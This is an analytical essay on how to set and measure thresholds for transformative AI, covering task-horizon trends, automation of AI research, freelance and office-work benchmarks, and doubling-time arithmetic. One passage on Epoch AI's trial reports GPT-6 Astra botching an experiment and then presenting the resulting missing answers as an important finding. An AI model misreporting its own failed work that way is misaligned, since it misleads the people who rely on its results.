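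Greenblatt defines parity as the point at which the leading company would be better off firing everyone working on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. He gave this a 30 percent chance by the end of 2028, with a median of early 2031. His estimate for 2028 was about 26 percent under a stricter standard, where firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5 percent, so he evidently expects AI that reaches parity by then to be close to replacing people entirely. His estimate for full automation had been around 15 percent before he saw how well AI did on large software projects, and he warned that his views were not very stable.

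No company is likely to run these tests. Cotra expects that nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it, so AI may reach adequacy without anyone noticing. The parity test compares two things a company would never do, and the company's managers could only estimate the result.

### Kwa's model of 99 percent automation

Thomas Kwa's February 2026 note for METR replaces the question of who could leave with a forecast of the share of AI research that AI can do. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa's has eight. Its two main equations are

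dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−v × (ln(C × S) − ln E)))

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human labor, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. When AI takes over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so dividing L by 1 − f gives the labor available for each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ set how much progress comes from more labor and more computing power, and β sets how quickly software improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast the share rises after that. Better software raises f, which speeds up further software research.

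A rough calculation gives nearly the same date as the full model. Kwa assumed that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of AI research in January 2026. With the middle values of his ranges, going from 37.5 to 99 percent automation requires about two million times as much effective compute. If software efficiency keeps growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, as Kwa assumed for 2026, reaching that level takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The median of his simulations is 2032, presumably in part because he assumes that computing power grows more slowly after 2029.

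In most of the simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Kwa calls this "clearly transformative", although AI in his model never automates everything and has no superhuman research taste. If he is right, forecasters who wait for a superhuman AI researcher are waiting too long. But his model uses a single curve for the automation of both research taste and coding. If choosing experiments is much harder to automate than writing code, the curve could flatten well before 99 percent, and the model can't show whether it will.

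Kwa preferred uplift to the time horizon partly because of one parameter in the AI Futures Model. The parameter sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Lifland replied that he doubted uplift would give a much narrower range, because there was very little evidence about current uplift or its trend. He also said that the probability Kwa's model gave to 99 percent automation before 2040 seemed implausibly high. The two agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better basis for a forecast by the end of 2026.

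Forecasts like Kwa's are very sensitive to the estimate of current uplift. In defending his view, Kwa used the AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.6 for the beginning of 2026, which corresponds to 37.5 percent automation. If automation had been at most 20 percent a year earlier, it was rising steeply, and on that trend AI would do 95 percent of AI research at a time horizon of 14 years. The AI Futures Project's median for the automated coder was 125 years. The project then corrected its uplift estimate to 1.8. Repeating Kwa's calculation with that figure gives a horizon of about one work year, less than a tenth of his result, yet no one can measure uplift nearly precisely enough to tell 1.6 from 1.8.

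### Thresholds set by AI companies

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July 2026, contains the most detailed company threshold. The threshold covers AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, which probably suits its models' strengths and is easier to measure.

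Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met after a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating AI research. To meet this second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling.

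Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, models gain a factor of nine in a normal year and a factor of 81 in a year at double the rate. Anthropic points out that doubling the rate is different from doubling its researchers' productivity. In Kwa's model, with his middle values and with computing power and software held constant, AI would have to multiply researchers' labor about 25-fold to double the pace of progress.

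The March 2025 version of the policy also had a lower threshold, which Anthropic described as the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The current policy allows for adding earlier or more measurable thresholds but does not set one for AI research.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers expected as well as observed progress.

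OpenAI describes its goals as jobs. Toner and colleagues note that it announced it wanted to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated research intern. An intern usually works on problems that someone else has chosen, so going from intern to researcher presumably requires much of the research taste that coding doesn't.

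### Attempts to name a task length

METR came close to naming a threshold horizon in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It assessed whether OpenAI's models might make AI researchers more than ten times as fast within six months. An aggressive extrapolation put the 50% horizon at up to 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought most reasonable methods would give less than 20 hours. It judged that even a horizon of that length would be too short for such a speed-up.

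Part of the reasoning is that agents would be too unreliable to work without people checking the results. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so agents would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. In at least some areas, METR thought, reviewing, correcting and understanding an agent's code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, so a tenfold speed-up would require almost full automation of engineering with minimal oversight. METR also observed that agents did worse in messy settings than on its tests. Some agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

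METR did not say what horizon would be enough to automate AI research. The best measured horizon has since reached twice the 20 hours METR considered safe, so its 2025 argument does not cover today's models.

In four of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers described a progression from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more that AI could do alone. One, a scientist at a leading AI company, guessed that reaching 40 hours would take "another five doublings". The best agent got there about 15 months later, after about four. This researcher attributed the 40-hour marker to METR, so it is not independent support for the 40 hours that worried David Rein. It is also unclear why 40 hours should be enough for research, since many researchers in the same study expected ideas to be the harder part.

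Toner and colleagues set a much higher threshold, concluding that a high degree of automation would probably require AI to "reliably complete tasks that would take humans multiple months, if not longer". They also listed abilities that an AI with a long task horizon may still lack, such as handling vague instructions and learning new skills on the job.

Greenblatt linked task lengths to speed-ups in a late 2025 essay for Redwood Research. Anthropic had said it expected extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Greenblatt thought this only about 6 percent likely, but he worked out what would have to happen beforehand for it to come true.

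| Engineering tasks AI usually completes inside the company | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|
| One day | 1.8 times |
| Two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| Many months | About 5 times |

In this scenario, full automation of research engineering follows about three months after the last row, and full automation of AI research two months after that. Greenblatt assumed that horizons were half as long on a company's own tasks as on METR's, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks would fall between the first two rows. The speed-ups are his reconstruction of an optimistic view and are larger than he expected. Even under that view, AI that usually completes many-month engineering tasks makes engineers only five times as fast, and AI research as a whole speeds up by less.

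*METR Time Horizons* predicted that a six-month horizon would probably be enough for AI companies to double the pace of their internal research. METR's November 2026 estimate was that Anthropic's pace had already roughly doubled, when the best published horizon was one work week, or 25 times shorter. Anthropic may have had stronger models in-house, and the estimate ranges widely, from about 1.3 to 3 times according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But a gap of more than four doublings in horizon length suggests that forecasters do not yet know how to convert a horizon into a research speed-up.

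### The trade between relevance and measurement

The main advantage of thresholds based on research is that they track something that matters in itself, such as a doubling in the pace of AI progress, whereas a long time horizon matters only for what it might lead to. But thresholds that capture the danger more directly tend to be harder to measure. A forecaster interviewed by Field and colleagues described the same tradeoff, saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.

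Research thresholds also give late warning. Toner and colleagues call information about how companies use AI a trailing indicator, whereas tests of ability can come before widespread use. A company can confirm that progress has doubled only afterward. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic can act sooner by counting the progress it expects, as it did that month, but the threshold then depends on a forecast and loses some of its advantage over an extrapolated time horizon.

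Outsiders can check very little of this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Whether a company appears to have crossed the line can depend on whether the reader has the public or the private information. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. No available method is precise enough to distinguish that figure from 2.

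Asking the staff is not a good substitute. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, and found that the staff survey behind it provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model's abilities.

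Kwa has tried to infer researchers' uplift from the amount of code Anthropic produces, but he acknowledges that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. One difficulty is that code becomes less valuable as it becomes easier to produce. A company may test many more ideas but find good ones only about as often as before, so its output of code would grow much faster than its research.

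A more detailed approach tracks individual kinds of work. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments, and the list may leave out tasks that matter. But repeated ratings could show whether AI is further behind in choosing experiments than in writing code, which a single figure for uplift would hide.

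## The view that only the automation of most work counts

Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effect on the whole economy. Companies that build AI employ a tiny share of the world's workers, so even a fully automated AI company would not qualify until its products had changed how most other people work. On this view, a time horizon measured on software is the wrong marker, however long it gets, because an AI that could write software alone for ten years might still be unable to run a hospital ward.

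### Why an eight-hour horizon does not automate a job

METR gives three reasons why an AI with an eight-hour horizon could not take over all jobs. First, eight hours is how long the tasks would take a newcomer, and an experienced employee gets much more done in a working day. Second, the tasks cover little beyond software, and METR expects horizons to vary greatly between fields. Third, most jobs don't consist of well-specified tasks that a program can score, because they involve other people and someone has to judge the quality of the work. METR's agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR assessed the work as a whole rather than with automatic tests.

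The best horizon is now about five times longer than eight hours, but that addresses only the point about newcomers. If experienced staff work ten times as fast as METR's contractors, a little over three doublings of the horizon make up the difference. But no horizon on software tasks, however long, can show whether an AI can do the work those tasks leave out. According to METR's July 2025 comparison, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and the benchmarks it covers hardly test the main skills of either.

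### Horizons in other fields

For that comparison, METR used nine existing benchmarks and ran almost no new experiments. It estimated how long the tasks take people and fitted its usual curve to published scores. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, as it does on METR's own tasks.

In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. When agents had to operate a computer through its screen or web pages, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap of five to seven doublings, but grew about as fast. METR put computer use about two years behind the other fields. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months. For questions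 about videos, METR could not find a meaningful horizon because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones.

These figures are rough, partly because many of the benchmarks have no measured human times. OSWorld, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, reports that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75 percent of failed examples, so part of the gap may have come from poor tools that developers could soon fix. METR also thinks it plausible that people build benchmarks in fields where AI is about to improve, which would leave slower fields underrepresented.

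AI has become better at using computers since then, but the newer results are scores, not time horizons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those minutes are the AI's working time, so they don't show how long a person would need.

Games also test how well models use a screen for long stretches. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win the strategy game Slay the Spire at all to winning over 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20 percent of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85 percent.

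### What a single threshold could mean

When fields differ this much, a forecaster who wants one threshold for the whole economy has to say how it combines them. An invented example shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose there are only three kinds of work:

- Software earns 10 percent of wages. Its 50% horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.8 months.
- Office work on a computer earns 50 percent. Its horizon is 50 times shorter, at 48 minutes, and doubles at the same pace.
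- Physical work earns 40 percent. Its horizon is also 48 minutes but doubles every 20 months, like Tesla's.

The table gives the time until a threshold of one work month is reached.

| What has to reach one work month | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 8 months |
| The arithmetic average of the three horizons | 14 months |
| Fields that earn at least half of all wages | 29 months |
| The geometric average of the three horizons | 30 months |
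| The slowest field | 13 years |

The arithmetic average depends almost entirely on the software horizon. When the average reaches one work month, the horizon is about three months for software, ten hours for office work and under an hour and a half for physical work. The geometric average gives the fields equal weight, but a very long horizon in one field can still offset a very short one in another.

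METR expects the date and speed of automation, in AI research or the whole economy, to depend on progress in the last skills AI masters. That supports using the slowest field to set the date, provided the economy needs that field. People could keep doing some work without delaying much else, so the forecaster has to decide which fields are necessary, and in the example that decision can move the date by more than ten years.

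A share of wages is closest to Karnofsky's wording, which refers to the tasks behind most full-time jobs. But jobs change as AI takes over parts of them. Cotra has described the same problem with a proposal by the software engineer Steve Newman to track the percentage of open issues on the code-sharing site GitHub that AI solves. Once AI can solve one type of issue, people use it for all issues of that type, and the issues that remain open are the ones AI can't solve. The percentage might therefore hardly change even if AI improved a lot. Karnofsky avoided this problem by using a fixed list of jobs, those that existed in 2016.

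Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reject weighting by economic size. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven, and that many tasks already don't justify the price of a top model. Their benchmark therefore covers fields such as chip design, biology and finance, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to find out where the best models matter most, but it can't show when AI has automated most work, because it omits much of that work.

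### Paid freelance work

Every row of the table assumes that each kind of work has a time horizon. The Remote Labor Index, a test of AI on freelance projects that clients had paid for, gives reason to doubt this for broad categories of work.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the index from 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Each AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

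The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety introduced the index in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The latest figures in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) come from comparisons that Anthropic published in November, which put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3 percent and both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent.

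The top score has doubled about every three months, though it can now double only once more. The increase came partly from better models and partly from changes to the testing setup. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticized each draft. It also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

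Cost matters because Karnofsky's definition requires AI to do the work at a price similar to a person's. The projects were worth about $600 on average. With a cap of $150 per attempt, each acceptable result cost up to $950 at Fable 5's success rate. A success rate of 41.3 percent would lower that maximum to about $360, not counting the cost of paying a person to sort the good results from the bad.

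GPT-6 Astra's software horizon is a poor predictor of its performance on this kind of work. Its 50% horizon is 40 hours. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, it should complete about 74 percent of software tasks that take a person 11.5 hours. It scored 20.8 percent on the index, where the median task takes that long.

A shorter horizon for freelance work would not solve the problem. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, success rates, if anything, rose slightly with time. It concluded that the time horizon model fits the index poorly. There were quick jobs that no model could do, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, while agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

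Fable 5 succeeded on fewer than 40 projects, so its success rate could fall gently with project length without the data showing it. A decline as steep as METR's would probably be visible. The human times follow a log-normal distribution, and the reported median and mean imply that about two thirds of the projects fall between 3 and 45 hours. On METR's curve, the odds of success at 45 hours would be about a tenth of the odds at 3 hours.

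Longer tasks may still be harder within each field, as the Center for AI Safety accepts for coding. The pattern disappears when many fields are mixed, because the kind of work then matters more than its length. A forecaster could still set a threshold for each field, but researchers may have no way to measure "a one-month horizon on most work". The share of projects completed is more workable for this purpose.

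Measuring that share requires human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people on older AI models, but the judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, while people gave it 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a malformed 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model and inspect it, and AI agents are still weak at operating such software.

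### Why another test gave a far higher score

The share of work that AI completes also depends on who chooses the tasks. In OpenAI's GDPval, AI produces the kind of document an office worker might produce, and people compare it with a professional's. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* gives examples, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment from a spreadsheet or answering a member of the public's question about a government savings plan.

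In GDPval's first results, raters preferred the work of Claude Opus 4.1 in 47 percent of cases, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*. That is 19 times the best score on the Remote Labor Index when it launched around the same time. Windfall Trust attributes the difference largely to the instructions. GDPval's tasks were self-contained and came with detailed specifications, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance briefs omitted many details, as clients' briefs do. The benchmarks also cover different fields, and a language model can produce an email or a spreadsheet much more easily than an animation.

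Neither figure measures a share of the economy. The index covers only work that clients send to freelancers over the internet, and GDPval leaves out most of the background knowledge that office workers rely on. In late 2025, a forecaster whose threshold was "half of office work" would have found it nearly reached on GDPval and very distant on the index.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work

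*Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) argues that higher benchmark scores don't reliably show that an AI has become better at knowledge work in practice. A more direct test is to give the AI tasks from a real workplace and judge the results as a manager would.

Epoch AI has done this with its own work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand part of his job to AI, which failed every task. Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. In October Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart report that each of six models received about as much context as a new hire, its own workspace and a Google account. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

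In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the requirements Epoch AI would set for an employee. They count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece. They also warn that meeting 65 percent of the requirements doesn't mean being 65 percent of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier ones.

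The mistakes were often errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but drew a chart too cluttered to read easily.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title. None met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch AI's index of general capability.

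A trial with so few tasks at one research organization can't represent most jobs. It may also understate progress, because Epoch AI removes tasks that AI has learned to do. Epoch dropped basic chart-making after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues expect people to adopt AI in this way, handing over each task once AI fully meets the standard. Average scores could then rise for years with little economic effect, until AI meets the standard on many tasks at about the same time and the economy changes rapidly.

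### Whether the outside world limits the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the change could be rapid. In their paper *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop and spread. Narayanan defended the idea in a conversation published in April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

An agent that books travel will meet situations its developers did not foresee. Narayanan thinks it can learn to handle them, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organizations. That experience takes time to accumulate, and customers may not want to use an agent that is still learning. The problem is worse where mistakes lose money, as when a shopping agent buys the wrong thing, than where they waste some of the user's time, as when a research assistant writes a poor report.

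Cotra's main answer was that skills may transfer. An AI that had practiced ten million times on video games and other simulated tasks might need only 10,000 examples of real work to become a lawyer. She also thought that agents lack a few particular abilities, such as noticing their own errors and learning from little data. Once those abilities reach human level, she thought, reliability could improve in many fields at once. She therefore disputed that agents are already capable and merely need years of work on their reliability.

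Narayanan agreed that successful transfer would count against the speed limit. He said the evidence most likely to change his mind would be an AI that learned, mostly in a laboratory, a real-world skill such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He also said it would be "a big shift" if a general personal assistant that worked well without special preparation appeared in 2025 or 2026.

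The evidence on assistants is now mixed. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and organize a calendar. But it still falls short on more than a quarter of the OSWorld 2.0 test, a large share for an assistant with access to someone's email and bank card. The Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with a strict speed limit. Its top score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year, and AI probably didn't learn animation and architecture mainly by working for clients during that time.

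Narayanan also expects the effects outside AI companies to be gradual, whatever happens inside them. Cotra suggested that competition might leave managers in charge only on paper, because they would have to let AI make the decisions if every rival did. Narayanan agreed that the world is heading that way, but he expects the change to take decades. A job is a bundle of tasks, and when AI takes over some of them, the job shifts toward the others. He expects running a company to keep changing in this way, as it did with the internet, with effects that are economically transformative but gradual.

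### Whether automated research would bring the rest

Cotra thinks waiting for broad automation means waiting too long. She worries that AI companies will use their systems mainly to develop better AI and hardware, and put off difficult products that would be much easier to build afterward. The effects on everyone else would then come late and suddenly. Cautious professions such as medicine and law might resist automation for a long time, but Cotra is more concerned about where the first explosive consequences appear. Harmful uses of AI may come early, because regulation and customers' preferences won't slow them down as they do useful ones.

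If this is right, a threshold set at the automation of most work would be a poor warning, because AI would pass it only after the decisive events. So far, the automation of AI research and of ordinary office work have advanced together. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, yet Fable 5.2, the same model with more safeguards, completed two fifths of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Companies have not put off automating office work until AI research is automated, which Cotra feared they might do.

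The counter-reply is that better AI does not by itself produce factories, chips or hands. Mollick, who studies how people work with AI, makes a related point in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but only on a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer, and adds that in most jobs using a computer is just one task among many.

Amdahl's law gives a rough limit on the growth possible from automating only computer work. Suppose half of the world's work happens on computers and AI does all of it at no cost. If the other half is still necessary and gets no more efficient, output can at most double, even if every office worker moves into physical work. Cotra's 2020 definition of transformative AI involves growth of roughly 30 percent a year, and at that rate output would double in less than three years. Growth could then continue only if AI also expanded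 or replaced physical labor.

Automated research could help with this by designing better robots and chips. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. But a design adds nothing to the economy until somebody builds it, and chip factories take years to build. So even if research became very fast, there would be a delay between automating AI research and automating most work. The length of that delay depends on how much physical industry can speed up, which can't be inferred from task horizons in software.

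The best recent evidence on physical skill comes from simulation. RoboDojo Sim tests how well a general language model controls two simulated robot arms. According to Hinchcliffe, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on it in Anthropic's own tests, while GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 percent. If the skill carries over to real machines, physical work may lag less than Tesla's 20-month doubling time suggests. That would also be the kind of transfer from the laboratory that Narayanan said would be most convincing.

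## How far apart the proposed thresholds are

Cotra's threshold of two work weeks is 80 hours of human work, and Lifland's threshold of ten work years is 20,000. The second is 250 times the first, but because horizons grow exponentially, the gap is only about eight doublings. How much that gap matters depends on how quickly horizons double and whether the later doublings are as easy as the earlier ones.

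### The thresholds in doublings and months

The best 50% horizon in November 2026 was about 40 hours, so a 50% horizon of H hours is log2(H/40) doublings away. For recent models, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a threshold of the same length at 80% reliability is about 2.3 doublings further away.

The table uses doubling times of 3.6 months, which Faisal gives for the latest models, and seven months, a round figure for the trend from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) put that trend at 196 days when it enlarged its task set in January. Cotra asked for agents that "consistently" succeed, which the table treats as 80 percent reliability. Rows without a name are for comparison.

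| Threshold | Proposed by | Doublings away | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work month, 50% | METR | 2.1 | 7 | 14 |
| Two work weeks, 80% | Cotra | 3.3 | 12 | 23 |
| 1.5 work months, 80% | Jurkovic | 5.0 | 18 | 35 |
| One work year, 50% | – | 5.6 | 20 | 39 |
| One work week, 99% | – | 7.7 | 28 | 54 |
| One work year, 80% | Kokotajlo | 8.0 | 29 | 56 |
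| Ten work years, 50% | – | 9.0 | 32 | 63 |
| Ten work years, 80% | Lifland | 11.3 | 41 | 79 |

A shorter task can come later if it requires higher reliability. Two weeks at 80 percent comes after a month at 50 percent, and one week at 99 percent comes after a year at 50 percent. If the 50 percent horizon is ten times the 80 percent horizon, each 80 percent threshold is one more doubling away.

These numbers are calculated from an assumed steady trend and are not a forecast. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) similarly extends METR's trends to a workday, week, month and year, and calls the resulting dates extrapolation. It gives a range for each date by redrawing the sample of AI models 10,000 times, but the range leaves out uncertainty about METR's tasks.

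The choice of threshold changes the forecast date less when horizons grow faster. METR's threshold and Lifland's are 9.2 doublings apart, which is 65 months at the slow pace and 33 at the fast one. At the fast pace, horizons would reach METR's threshold in mid-2027 and Lifland's in spring 2030. At that pace, two forecasters who disagree only about whether AI needs a one-month or a one-year horizon, at the same success rate, would give dates 13 months apart.

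### If the pace changes

The pace may slow. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. Its author thought AI companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for success, and could not keep expanding it so fast for much more than a year. The November measurements show no slowdown yet. If it came a year from now, AI would still reach METR's threshold in seven months, before the slowdown, but would take 68 months instead of 41 to reach Lifland's.

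The AI Futures Model is even more sensitive to the growth assumption. Kwa noted for METR that its forecast date for an automated coder can move between 2028 and 2050, depending on whether each doubling of the task horizon is assumed to be easier or harder than the last. That 22-year range is eight times as long as the 33 months between METR's threshold and Lifland's.

A simplified version in calendar time shows where this sensitivity comes from. Suppose the next doubling takes D months and each later one takes g times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

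months = D × (1 − g^n) / (1 − g)

The table uses 3.6 months for D.

| Threshold | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month, 50% | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 1.5 work months, 80% | 15 | 18 | 22 |
| One work year, 80% | 20 | 29 | 41 |
| Ten work years, 80% | 25 | 41 | 70 |

If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, any number of them would take at most 36 months in total. The horizon would become infinite in late 2029, and AI would cross every threshold before then.

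Whether task horizons grow exactly exponentially hardly affects the date for the one-month threshold, but it moves the date for Lifland's by almost four years. The AI Futures Model gives such a wide range of dates partly because its forecasters require such long horizons.

That debate will be hard to settle with past data. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, because it has seen no evidence that growth is slowing. But Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the enlarged task set and found that they matched past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

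### Whether doublings are equal steps

Counting doublings also assumes that going from 40 to 80 hours is as big a step for AI as going from five work years to ten. The October 2026 reanalysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, which replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, gives reason to doubt this. The curve, f, is the same for all the AI systems in their data. In the simpler of their two versions,

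ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log2 t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α is the AI's ability, and β sets how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. They repeatedly fitted the curve to about four fifths of the 79 families of related tasks and predicted the results on the rest. Both of their versions scored better than the straight line on all 12 measures they used.

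The curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes some doublings much easier than others. This hardly affects recent horizons, because the flexible and straight-line curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems.

This unevenness matters more for the thresholds because every threshold in the table is longer than METR's longest tasks at the time, which took 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same line. The flat stretch they found covers 3.9 doublings. If another stretch of that length started at one work month, it would extend past one work year, and AI might cross both thresholds at nearly the same time.

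A steep stretch would have the opposite effect. Cotra argues that people can divide long projects into shorter parts, which is a reason to expect a flat stretch. Byrnes's lidar example, in which months of work produced a new way of thinking about the device, is a reason to expect a steep one. METR's November tasks reach greater lengths, but Faisal says most of their human completion times are estimates.

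Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's ability, α, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these ability estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure ability on its tasks well even where its conversion into hours is wrong. That would be enough for comparing models, but a threshold of one work month also requires the conversion to be right.

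### Errors in the level and in the growth rate

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, but it changes when AI appears to cross a threshold, because a threshold is a fixed number of hours. With the factor of 2.3 from ErnestScribbler's robustness check, an AI with a measured horizon of one work month might really have a horizon of 73 or 384 hours. That moves the crossing date by about eight months at the slow pace, twice as much as at the fast pace. A 10 percent error in the doubling time, more than ErnestScribbler found in any version of the analysis, moves the crossing date by less than a month for METR's threshold and about four months for Lifland's.

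The long range of the data also makes the estimated growth rate less sensitive to errors in individual measurements. Kwa points out that the slope of the trend is similar whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds.

This protection is weaker when errors are larger for long tasks than for short ones. In its March note on modeling choices, METR (2026) estimated that 80 percent of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With that much noise, the tasks listed as longest probably include many whose times are overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has warned that METR could be misjudging the acceleration of 2025, because most of the longer tasks had no measured human times.

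Suppose the latest horizon is 20 hours, not 40, but the one-hour figure from March 2025 is correct. The horizon then doubled 4.3 times in 20 months instead of 5.3 times, and the doubling time is 4.6 months instead of 3.8. The wait for a one-month horizon rises from 8 months to 14. An error confined to long tasks distorts the forecast more than one that affects all tasks equally, because it overstates both the current horizon and its growth rate.

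It may be unclear when AI has crossed a threshold. Cotra gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's task horizon, a range of 3.6 doublings, which is about the same as the gap between one work month and one work year.

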